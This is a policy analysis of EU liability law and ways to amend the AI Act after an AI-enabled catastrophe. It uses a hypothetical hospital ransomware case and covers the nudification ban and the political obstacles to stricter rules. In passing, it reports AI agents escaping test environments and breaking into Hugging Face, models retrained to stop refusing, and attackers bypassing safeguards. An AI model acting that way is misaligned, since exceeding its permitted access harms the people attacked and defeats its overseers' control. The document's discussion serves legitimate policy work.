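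In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove. The Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024) updates the proposal to match the final AI Act.

The first would have let a court order a company to hand over evidence about a high-risk AI system, even before the victim had filed a claim, if the claim looked plausible and the company had already refused to share the evidence. If a defendant disobeyed such an order during a lawsuit, the court would have presumed that the defendant had broken the duty in question.

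The second part would have made causation easier to prove. Victims would still have had to prove that a company neglected a safety duty and that its AI system's output caused their injury. But the court would have presumed that the neglect led to the output if this was reasonably likely and the duty existed to prevent that kind of damage. The company could have tried to prove otherwise.

The directive would have done little about catastrophic misuse. Its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, and a general chatbot is usually not one. The directive also excluded cases where an AI system only gave advice and a person then acted on it, because the Commission thought causation was no harder to prove in those cases than in ones without AI. It therefore would not have covered a terrorist who followed a model's instructions for making a nerve agent, though it might have covered an AI agent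 that broke into a power station by itself. In September 2024 a study for Parliament recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI and combining fault-based with strict liability, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement", as IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reported. Commissioner Jozef Síkela later blamed "a big reluctance" among national governments, according to Soares's *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (2026). The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised the EU's approach to AI at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have had some influence,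 but the proposal's prospects were already poor.

### What victims can use now

Victims can still sue under national liability laws, which differ across the 27 member states, and under product liability law, which the EU has just modernised. Member states must write the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, one day earlier than first set, under the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Models already on sale by then, unless substantially changed by an update, stay under the 1985 rules, which left the meaning of "product" unclear for new technologies.

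The new directive makes clear that software is a product, even if it runs in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, which is important for companies that license their models to others. The victim need not be a customer. However, only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
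- damage to property, unless its owner uses it only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for work.

Claimants get help proving their case. Once a claim is plausible, the defendant has to disclose relevant evidence, whether or not its system is high-risk. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the system was probably defective, or that the defect probably contributed to the damage. Member states may not cap damages.

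A developer still has several defences. It is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service, or that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The second defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. Member states may remove this defence for particular types of product. A developer that still controls its software, for example because it keeps updating a model, normally cannot argue that a defect arose after release. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. That should protect a university, but a company that publishes weights to attract customers might not qualify.

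### A hospital attack in court

In the earlier example, a gang locks one hospital's records with a model's help, and three people die as a result. Suppose the developer released the model in January 2027 and runs it as an online service. Suppose also that the gang used a well-known trick to get past the model's safeguards, and that the model found a flaw in the hospital's records software.

| Who sues | Whom | Under which law | The hardest part |
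|---|---|---|---|
| The families | The gang | National law | Finding the gang and its money |
| The families | The maker of the records software | Product liability | Showing that the flaw made the software defective |
| The families | The model's developer | Product liability | Showing that the model was defective |
| The families | The hospital | National law | Showing that its security was careless |
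| The hospital | The model's developer | National law | Showing fault, and causation despite the gang's crime |

The maker of the records software is probably the easiest company to sue. According to one of the directive's recitals, a manufacturer remains fully liable when an outsider exploits a security flaw that made its product defective. The maker might escape liability if it had supplied a security update that the hospital never installed.

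The families would find it harder to show that the AI model was defective, because it did what its user asked. Using a kitchen knife to commit murder does not make the knife defective. Courts have to consider how people can be expected to use a product, including some misuse, but the directive's examples of misuse are those of an inattentive machine operator and a child. A recital on obvious malfunctions refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which rules out extortion. The families could reply that the company must have foreseen this attack, because the Code of Practice lists cyberattacks among the risks every signatory must assess.

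The families' best argument probably comes from the AI Act. Under the directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage in question. If the developer had known about the gang's trick for weeks and done nothing, the families could argue that it had broken its duty under Article 55 to mitigate systemic risks. The developer would answer that Article 55 protects society from large-scale harm, not individual patients from one gang. The directive is too new for any court to have decided this.

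Under the directive, the gang's crime does not reduce the developer's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. But the families first have to show that the defect was one of the causes. The developer could argue that the gang would have found the flaw anyway, or would have used a model it could download for free. The gang's conversations with the model would be the best evidence, and the court could order the developer to produce any it still had. The families would have a good case if the gang had failed for a month before the model found the flaw in an hour, but almost none if the model had only tidied up code that already worked.

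The hospital cannot use the directive to recover the cost of rebuilding its network. It would have to prove negligence under national law. The gang's crime is a bigger obstacle there, because countries differ on when someone else's deliberate act ends an earlier wrongdoer's responsibility. Such a claim is generally stronger if the defendant had a duty to prevent that act, as a security guard has a duty to prevent burglary. It is much less clear whether an AI developer owes a hospital a similar duty.

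Two changes to the facts would weaken the families' case. If the gang had stolen an unreleased model, the developer could show that it had never put the model on the market, and the product liability claim would normally fail. If the gang had instead poisoned the patients by following the model's instructions, the developer could point out that the directive does not treat information as a product. The families would then have to argue that the software was defective because it did not refuse to help.

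### The revival in autumn 2026

The summer's testing incidents renewed attention to developer liability. Product liability gave Hugging Face no remedy because it is a company and one of the models that broke into it was unreleased. In the United States, OpenAI faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

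On 22 October the European Parliament debated global rules for AI. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called for the withdrawn liability directive to be revived. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, called for a liability act that also covers testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Axel Voss, a German conservative who had led Parliament's work on the withdrawn directive, included liability requirements in his proposal for an international inspection regime.

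Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped lead the negotiations on the AI Act, has made the fullest case for making developers liable. According to Soares, he argues that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims, and that fault and causation remain hard to prove, particularly when an AI system makes its own decisions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI policy, says European businesses also lack full protection when big companies run harmful experiments (interview in Jahangir, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026).

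These arguments fit loss of control better than misuse. The old directive would have helped Hugging Face somewhat, because it covered harm to companies and harm caused by AI systems acting by themselves. It would have done much less for someone hurt by a criminal who used a model as an adviser. Van Sparrentak's version could help with misuse in at least one case, the theft of an unreleased model, if it made the developer liable for what the thief did.

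Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested something similar for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to a Politico report that Stanciuc cites. It is unclear whether such a company would also have to pay for an attack that a customer directed.

OpenAI had taken a different position in April, when it supported an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for "critical harms" such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that a developer would get this protection only if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports.

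The Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes nearly the opposite in an American model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, as the law already does for ultra-hazardous activities such as blasting. Porcaro (2026) makes the same comparison in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Harm is catastrophic if it includes at least 100 deaths, more than 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. The families in the hospital case would probably not have to prove a defect, but they would have to argue that shutting down one hospital is a significant disruption.

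### Objections and replies

Politicians most often object to the cost. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen has argued that more liability rules could stifle innovation and investment, according to Lagodinsky, who disagrees with her in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* (2025). Voss told Euronews (2025) that the real burden on start-ups is dealing with 27 national systems, which he thinks benefits only the big technology companies. CEPS's *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025) argues for a regulation, which would avoid that problem. Voss's adviser says in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* that the directive would not have required companies to redesign anything, and that 85% of products and services on the EU market already have insurance.

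These replies work well for common rules on evidence but less well for strict liability, which most businesses in the Commission's consultation considered disproportionate. A strict rule could spare small developers by covering only the largest models, though customers of the developers it covers would probably pay part of the cost. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' markets, presumably because a company that has to pay for what others do with its model would rather control the products built on it. Fewer releases of the most dangerous open-weight models might be a benefit.

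Others object that the law already covers these harms. Industry representatives told Euronews (2025) that the new product liability rules are enough, and a Liberal MEP, quoted in Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, said there was "no known case" outside existing law. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, considers the AI Act a complete set of rules. But the AI Act does not compensate victims, and product liability does not cover the hospital's own losses or most damage from unreleased models. National law lets those victims sue, so the dispute is over whether they could win. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the American law professor Anat Lior says that courts can often infer fault from the circumstances, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. That is much harder with misuse, because the model may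 have worked normally.

Damages from a catastrophe could also be more than any company can pay. Suppose a developer worth €20 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that does €500 billion of damage. The expected damage is €500 million a year, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only €20 million a year, or 4% of the expected damage. Even under strict liability, it would have too little reason to spend on safeguards.

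Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap. Parliament suggested it in 2020, together with strict liability for the operators of certain AI systems, and the withdrawn directive would have required the Commission to consider both after five years. If the law required €100 billion of cover, the insurer would expect to pay out €100 million a year, so it would charge the developer at least that much and might insist on better safeguards first. But insurers usually set prices from past losses, and catastrophic misuse has produced none. If no insurer would offer the cover, the requirement would amount to a ban.

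International conventions on nuclear accidents make the plant's operator strictly liable, usually up to a limit, and require it to have insurance or other funds for that amount. The EU could do the same for the largest AI developers, with a compensation fund for damage above the limit. The product liability directive already lets member states set up funds, preferably without public money, for victims of defective products when the liable company is insolvent. An AI fund could pay victims even when nobody could establish which model the attackers had used. But if all developers contributed the same amount, the fund would give them little extra reason to be careful.

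## How the Act could be changed after a catastrophe, and how fast

Approval before release, strict liability and a compensation fund would need new legislation. Other changes could come sooner, because the Act lets the Commission adjust some rules. The table ranks the routes from fastest to slowest, assuming everyone involved treats the matter as urgent. The times are rough estimates based on how long similar measures have taken.

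| Route | Likely time | A change it suits | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New guidelines | Weeks | Treating people who strip out a model's safeguards as providers | Only a court, afterwards |
| Revising the Code of Practice | 2 to 9 months | Reporting near misses within days | Any company, by not signing |
| Delegated act | 2 to 8 months | Lowering the compute threshold | Parliament or the Council |
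| Common rules by implementing act | 3 to 9 months | Making the Code's safeguards binding on every provider | National governments |
| Amending the Act | 4 months to several years | Requiring approval before release | Parliament or the Council |
| Waiting for a scheduled review | 2028 or 2029, then an amendment | Rethinking how the EU supervises AI | Parliament or the Council |

### Guidelines and the Code of Practice

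Guidelines are the quickest route because Parliament and the Council have no vote on them. The Commission published its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models about three months after opening a public consultation, and in an emergency it could skip the consultation.

Suppose attackers used an open-weight model that someone had retrained to stop refusing dangerous requests and then put online. That person normally has no duties as a provider, because the retraining used far less than a third of the original compute. The one-third figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act, so the Commission could replace it with a test of whether the change removes safeguards. But guidelines can only interpret existing duties, and the Court of Justice could reject the new interpretation. The Commission would also find it hard to fine someone under guidelines issued after the attack.

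The first Code of Practice took just over nine months, from the opening meeting in September 2024 to publication in July 2025. A short update could be much faster. It might, for example, require signatories to report near misses within five days or to protect their models' weights against foreign states. But a company can refuse to sign the update, and Meta and DeepSeek never signed the first Code.

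Until July 2026, the Commission could approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" in the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, removed this power. According to its recitals, codes have limited legal effect and so do not need formal approval. The loss may be small, because it was never clear what general validity would have meant for a company that had not signed.

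### Rules that bind every provider

The Commission can use delegated acts to change the compute threshold, the criteria for designating models and the lists of information that providers must document. It first consults experts from the member states and then notifies Parliament and the Council. Under Article 97, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, either institution has three months to object and can extend that period by another three. If the Commission notified them of a delegated act on 1 April 2027, it would normally enter into force in early July, or in October after an extension. It could enter into force within days if both institutions said they would not object. Unlike some other EU laws, the AI Act has no emergency procedure that lets a delegated act take effect at once.

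Blocking a delegated act is difficult. It takes either a majority of all members of Parliament or at least 20 of the 27 governments in the Council, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Neither majority seems likely soon after a catastrophe.

Lowering the threshold from 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would bring in the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. This would change nothing if the attackers used one of the most capable closed models, because that model is already in the systemic-risk class. If they used a small, efficient model, the Commission would have a good reason to lower the threshold, since Article 51 lets it adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. It could act even faster on a single dangerous model by designating that model under its existing powers.

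Changing the lists of information that companies must provide may be more useful. GovAI wants companies to report in a standard format how much their models help with biological weapons. The Commission could probably add such a report to Annex XI, which lists the required technical documentation, and companies that have not signed the Code would have to produce it too. A company might object that the power to amend the annex is meant for keeping up with technological developments, not for imposing new tests. Even if the Commission won that dispute, each company would still decide how much risk to accept.

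The Commission could go further by adopting common rules, through an implementing act, for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Article 56 allows this only if the Code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds it inadequate. The Code was ready about three weeks before the deadline, so only the second condition remains. The Commission has already declared the Code adequate and would have to reverse that decision. This would be easier to justify if a company had followed the Code fully and its model had still contributed to a mass killing. The Omnibus requires the Commission to keep evaluating whether codes achieve their objectives, so it would have a regular occasion to reconsider.

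A committee of national officials votes on common rules, and Parliament has no veto. If the rules concern human health or safety, as these arguably would, the Commission needs a qualified majority in favour, which means at least 15 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Commission could copy much of the text from the Code, so drafting need not take long.

Article 55 already requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, and common rules could specify how, for example by requiring identity checks for customers who want advanced help with virology. A rule requiring providers to wait for the AI Office's permission before releasing a model would add a new duty, and a court would very likely strike it down.

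### Amending the Act

Requiring approval before a model is released therefore needs a full amendment. So does imposing duties on platforms that host models, or giving emergency orders a secure legal basis. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and its duties for model providers began a year later.

The EU can be much faster. On 17 March 2021, the Commission proposed the COVID certificate, which let people prove they had been vaccinated, had tested negative or had recovered. Parliament agreed a week later to use its urgent procedure, negotiators reached a deal on 20 May, and the law applied from 1 July, 106 days after the proposal. At the same pace, if attackers struck on 1 March 2027 and the Commission proposed an amendment a week later, the new rules would apply from 22 June.

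This is probably close to the best case. Most governments wanted the certificate because it made travel easier, and national health officials had already agreed guidelines on vaccination certificates that January. The law also expired after a year, which made it easier to accept. An approval rule would have none of these advantages unless someone prepared it beforehand. It would also need an authority with enough skilled testers. If the rule applied from 22 June and the testers arrived in December, the authority would have to either block every new model for six months or approve models it had not properly examined.

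### The scheduled reviews

The Act sets a timetable for reviewing its rules. *Article 112* requires the European Commission to assess the prohibited practices and the list of high-risk uses every year. Broader reviews, including one of the supervision system, are due by 2 August 2028, and a review of the whole Act is due by 2 August 2029, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission can propose an amendment before any of these dates, so they matter mainly when a change is not urgent.

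The first yearly assessment, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), came out on 20 May 2026 but analysed incidents only up to the end of May 2025, almost a year earlier. The Commission sorted 3,791 incidents from a database that relies mostly on news reports, and found that almost half were outside the Act's scope or sufficiently covered by other EU laws. About 30% were relevant enough to examine closely. Most of the member states it consulted saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices, often because the existing prohibitions had applied for only a few months.

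One government suggested prohibiting AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission thought that existing laws, such as the directive on attacks against information systems, covered the risk well enough, and marked the idea for further monitoring. The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks began about four months after the report appeared. The prohibition would probably not have stopped it. The attackers used software that security professionals had built to test defences, and it would have been easy to argue that this software was not "intended" to distribute malware.

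A high-risk use is easier to add because a delegated act is enough, but the new use must fall within one of the eight areas in Annex III. These include education, employment and border control, according to Osborne Clarke's consolidated text. None of the eight covers helping a terrorist with chemistry.

### How the sexual deepfakes changed the Act

In one case, misuse has led the EU to tighten the Act. In late December 2025, the social network X introduced picture editing with Grok, xAI's chatbot. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes how users made and posted huge numbers of sexual deepfakes of women and girls. Regulators almost immediately opened investigations into X under the Digital Services Act and data protection law.

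The AI Act required companies to label deepfakes but did not prohibit the tools that made these images. The closest prohibitions, on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities, did not apply. The tools use victims' pictures, often without the victims knowing, and the European Commission concluded that this does not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour.

A bill to amend the Act was already pending when the scandal broke. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus about five weeks earlier, on 19 November 2025, mainly to delay and simplify rules. The proposal did not ban nudification tools, but Parliament added a ban in its position of 26 March 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the "urgent need for explicit regulatory prohibition" as the reason. The Council also wanted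 a ban. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, six weeks after Parliament settled its position.

Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to a European Parliament press release. The vote covered the whole Omnibus, including the delays to the rules for high-risk systems, so the abstentions are weak evidence of doubts about the ban. The Council adopted the text on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication. The ban has applied since 2 December. It became law about seven months after the scandal began and took effect after about eleven.

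The scheduled review contributed almost nothing. The Commission published its report identifying a "potential regulatory gap" for these tools 13 days after negotiators had agreed to close the gap.

Under the ban, companies may not sell systems made to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. They also may not sell a general image tool if such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical changes and the tool lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, and the company must correct misuse that it observes or others report. Businesses and other professional users break the ban only if they use a system in order to make such material. Private individuals' use of these systems is still governed by criminal law.

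Lawmakers wrote the ban with the Grok images in mind, but it does not cover all of them. Many showed women in bikinis, and Seck and Maier point out that the versions proposed in March would not necessarily have covered those. The final text is no broader on this point, since it covers only intimate parts and sexually explicit activity.

### Why the ban moved quickly, and whether a frontier rule could

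After a catastrophe, the model's role in the deaths might be unclear. Investigators could need months to establish which model the attackers used and how much it helped, and the model's developer might dispute their findings. Some of the pressure to act would fade if legislators waited for the investigation, but they could easily regulate the wrong thing if they acted sooner.

Adding the ban to the Omnibus, a bill that was already open, saved months because nobody had to draft a new proposal or assign committees. The Omnibus also had to be in force by 2 August 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply that day. Governments and companies that wanted the delay therefore had good reason to finish quickly, which sped up the ban too. As of early December 2026, no bill to change the duties on systemic-risk models seems to be open, and no comparable deadline is coming.

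Parliament and the Council also agreed on the aim, which Seck and Maier call remarkable at a time when the EU was mostly deregulating. Few companies would publicly defend a tool that makes fake nude images of strangers, and most can block such images without losing much business. Stricter rules for frontier models would cost more and affect legitimate customers, so agreement would be harder to reach.

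The wording of the ban might still be useful. A parallel rule could forbid a company to release a model if help with a biological weapon is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks adequate safeguards. No authority would have to approve the model first. This rule would be harder to apply than the ban, because almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows a real person naked, but an expert may need a laboratory to judge whether an answer about viruses would help a terrorist.

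The two harms also require different standards of protection. A filter that stops 99% of attempts to make sexual deepfakes prevents most of the harm. But with the same success rate against requests for help with a weapon, one determined person who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming that each attempt is independent. Seck and Maier had complained that the March versions did not explain which safeguards would be enough. The European Union's final recitals list examples, including refusal training and content filters. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The recitals do not set an acceptable failure rate, which may be tolerable for images but would be the most important omission for weapons.

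### Writing the amendments in advance

The usual argument for preparing legislation early is that a crisis creates a short period when politicians can do things that were impossible before. They have no time to invent a policy, so they adopt one that somebody has already written. The political scientist John Kingdon described this pattern in the 1980s and called such periods "policy windows". Both European examples fit the pattern, since the COVID certificate drew on guidelines from two months earlier and the deepfake ban was added to a bill already in progress.

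But a draft that is ready when a crisis comes can still be flawed. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, four governments proposed making phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications. The proposal made little progress until the London bombings of July 2005. The Commission put forward its own version that September, and Parliament approved it in December. The resulting Data Retention Directive was law for eight years before the Court of Justice annulled it in 2014 because it interfered with privacy far more than necessary. The directive, like the AI Act, rested on the EU's power to regulate the single market.

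This is a serious warning for anyone preparing AI rules, since people frightened by an attack will not read a draft very critically. It is also a reason to publish drafts early, so that companies, civil liberties groups and security researchers have time to look for mistakes and the AI Office can test the rules on existing models. A draft that one campaign group kept private until an attack would not get these checks. The drafters could also give the rules an expiry date, so that legislators would have to defend them again after the fear had passed.

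Preparing early could also reduce the tendency to legislate for the last event. After a biological attack, politicians would probably concentrate on biology, even if the next attacker was more likely to use a model for hacking. People drafting before any attack have to consider several possibilities. They could prepare separate texts for a company that ignored its own safety framework, a company that followed the Code but accepted too much risk, and attackers who used downloaded weights. Common rules might be enough for some of these cases, while others would need an amendment. It would then matter less if the investigation took a few months, because the EU would have texts other than an approval rule to choose from.

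Some people think it is a mistake to wait for a disaster, because the EU would find it hard to explain to the victims why it had not already adopted a rule that was good enough to adopt the day after an attack. Defossez and Napier (2026), in *Is the EU AI Act future proof?*, make a related criticism of the whole Act. They argue that it puts a fast-changing technology into fixed risk categories and will need "continuous reactive amendments" to remain relevant, an approach they call "regulatory firefighting".

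The Act's history partly supports Defossez and Napier, since legislators amended it less than two years after it entered into force. But most of those amendments delayed or simplified rules, and the new prohibitions were the main response to a new harm. The criticism also applies more to AI systems than to the most capable models. A system's category depends largely on its intended purpose, while the provider of a systemic-risk model has to reassess the risks for as long as the model is in use, and the Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without a new law. Defossez and Napier are more convincing when they say that a rigid compute threshold encourages companies to find ways around it, because even if the Commission moves the threshold, companies can aim to stay just below the new one.

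The best argument for waiting is that the costs of a strict rule are fairly certain and its benefits are not. That is a reasonable argument against requiring approval for every frontier model now, but a much weaker one against an emergency power that would cost companies almost nothing until someone used it. The EU already has such a power over online platforms, a crisis mechanism that legislators added to the Digital Services Act in spring 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, while still negotiating the law. If a board of national regulators recommends it, the Commission can require very large platforms to take special measures for up to three months, and can extend that period once by up to three more.

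A similar power in the AI Act could let the Commission suspend a model's dangerous abilities for three months without first showing that the provider had broken a rule. Investigators would have time to find out what happened, and legislators would be under less pressure to write permanent rules in the first few weeks. But legislators would have to add this power to the Act now, before a catastrophe has produced enough political agreement to pass an amendment.

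## What stands in the way of stricter rules

A stricter rule has to pass through the EU's institutions and then work in practice, and a catastrophe would help far more with the first. It could change votes in Parliament within a week, but the EU would still have to train people to test models, and no rule could retrieve weights that attackers had already downloaded.

### The competitiveness agenda

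In September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's weak competitiveness. According to Lazaro Cabrera (2025) in *Europe's Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk*, Draghi cited the Act as an example of rules that burden technology companies. The Commission then announced five initiatives to simplify EU law, one of them covering digital rules. Industry also pressed for simpler rules. OpenAI wrote that the sheer quantity of EU regulation posed "an existential challenge" to the EU's future. The EU AI Champions Initiative, which backs €150 billion of planned investment, complained that unclear risk categories made businesses hesitate to adopt AI.

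Lazaro Cabrera feared that "targeted" changes would gut the Act, as had happened with the simplification of the EU's sustainability rules. This was partly right, since the Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems. But the Omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models almost untouched, which suggests that the competitiveness agenda is a weaker obstacle to frontier rules than to most others. The rules for high-risk systems affect thousands of European businesses, while the duties on systemic-risk models affect perhaps 15 companies. Among the best-known of these, only Mistral is based in the EU. Most European businesses would notice a stricter rule only if the best models became more expensive or arrived later.

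How much growth to give up for safety is a political judgement. A mass killing would change that judgement, but the change might not last. After the Rana Plaza factory collapse killed more than 1,100 people in Bangladesh in 2013, campaigners demanded a law on companies' supply chains. The EU adopted one in 2024, and the Commission proposed to weaken it less than a year later. An attack inside Europe would surely have a stronger political effect, but the EU could still weaken a hastily adopted approval rule in its next round of simplification.

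### A divided Parliament and an undecided Commission

The parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagree about whether AI needs more rules. In the debate of 22 October 2026, Arba Kokalari said the Greens and Socialists seemed to be living on "a completely different planet", Stanciuc reports. Kokalari argued that Europe cannot shape global rules while its developers fall behind those in the United States and China. Soares reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, answered that AI agents were escaping their test environments and getting better at hacking.

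The Socialists, the Greens and the Left together hold about a third of Parliament's seats. They would fall short of a majority even with every liberal vote, so a stricter law almost certainly needs support from the centre-right.

Some of that support may exist already. Axel Voss, a member of von der Leyen's German party, said on a Politico podcast that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" it should be, and that the Commission's working methods do not suit such a fast-changing technology (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In the October debate he also called for compulsory testing before AI systems reach the market, but as part of an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A politician can support such a regime without accepting a rule that only the EU applies. Parliament's constitutional affairs committee has also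 backed a global agreement inspired by nuclear non-proliferation. It is probably easier to agree on a treaty that other countries have yet to accept than on a law that would apply next year.

The Commission's hesitation matters more than the split in Parliament, because with few exceptions only the Commission can propose a law. In September, the New York Times reported that von der Leyen and the other commissioners had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly. According to Uuk's summary, they were weighing what the EU might lose economically and geopolitically if it acted and other countries did not follow. Von der Leyen had just promised in a speech that Europe would help shape the AI race. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) describes a mixed response from members of Parliament, with sceptics pointing out that most leading developers are based outside the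 EU. The usual reply is that the Act applies to anyone who sells in the EU, wherever they are based.

These positions would probably shift after a catastrophe. Kokalari co-led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, which banned nudification tools, so the centre-right sometimes accepts new rules. But in that case everyone could see what Grok had done, because users posted the pictures publicly. If nobody could show what a model had contributed to an attack, members who oppose new rules could reasonably say that the AI Act was the wrong law to change.

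### American pressure

Henna Virkkunen has acknowledged that the US government opposes international AI regulation because it expects such rules to hold back innovation. President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". The EU also has to worry about US trade retaliation. In September 2025, after the Commission fined Google almost €3 billion, Trump threatened an investigation that could have led to tariffs. Kim van Sparrentak thinks the Commission has already given way, and urged it in October to "stop scrapping rules to please" Trump.

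American pressure makes stricter rules harder to adopt, but it has not made enforcement impossible. The Commission withdrew the liability directive soon after American criticism, yet it has continued to punish American companies. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the EU fined large technology companies billions of euros in the last week of July 2026. Two days after that report appeared, the Commission gained its powers over model providers.

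The US government does not object in principle to government control of AI models, since it forced Anthropic to withdraw two in June. After a catastrophe, it might well restrict the model before the EU did. A similar European measure would then add little to the burden on American companies, and the White House would have less reason to retaliate. The case is harder if the US government decides that the model is safe enough, or wants to keep the evidence secret, and the EU disagrees.

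In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that the EU has since renewed its push for a global pact. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered an opening but would take time, and Virkkunen is pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The EU also supports Finland and Norway's plan for an international body to monitor AI safety, a plan that 20 other countries have signed.

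The midterms probably matter less for a treaty than some people hope, because Congress cannot negotiate one and ratification takes two-thirds of the Senate. A domestic American law would help the EU more, though Trump could veto it. If companies already had to give test results to an American regulator, it would be hard to call a European demand for the same results unreasonable.

### Dependence on American models

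Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview mainly to American companies and agencies, so European banks, software companies and governments could not use it to test their own defences. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) warned that this could leave Europe more exposed to attack. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, later got restricted access. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) says this followed intense lobbying. In July the Commission published an action plan on AI and cybersecurity with nine measures and no new legislation. *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* (The Record) links the plan to the worry that Europe's access to frontier models "depends entirely on foreign powers".

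Opponents of stricter rules can argue that providers would release their models late in Europe, or not at all. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could interpret images, and Apple delayed some AI features there. Both companies blamed EU regulation, though their complaints were mainly about data protection and competition law.

European banks' trouble getting access to Mythos is weaker evidence that strict rules keep AI models out of Europe, because EU rules did not cause it. Anthropic restricted the model because of what it could do, and the US government later imposed export controls on Anthropic's models for its own reasons. A more lenient AI Act would not have given the banks access any sooner. IAPP reported that OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model with strong hacking abilities, so the Commission's role as a regulator does not always prevent it from getting access.

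A company's decision to leave the EU market should depend on how much a rule costs it. Suppose an American developer has annual revenue of €50 billion, earns a fifth of it in the EU, and keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit. Leaving would cost it €1 billion a year in profit. It would have little reason to leave over a testing rule that costs €200 million a year, but it might leave if the EU blocked its newest models for six months at a time or imposed unlimited liability for damage. The threat of withdrawal is therefore a better argument against slow approval or unlimited liability than against customer checks or faster reporting.

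Europe's dependence is also a reason to use the leverage it has. Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Green, told Parliament in May that Europe should "mobilise" its market and regulatory power to obtain Mythos, according to Agence Europe. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, thinks the real dependence is on the infrastructure that models run on, which would take years to replace.

A large cyberattack could make this obstacle worse. European hospitals and power companies would immediately want the best American models to find the flaws in their systems, so the Commission would be reluctant to threaten the companies that supply those models. After a biological attack, by contrast, the Commission could restrict a model's help with virology without weakening computer security.

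### What EU law allows

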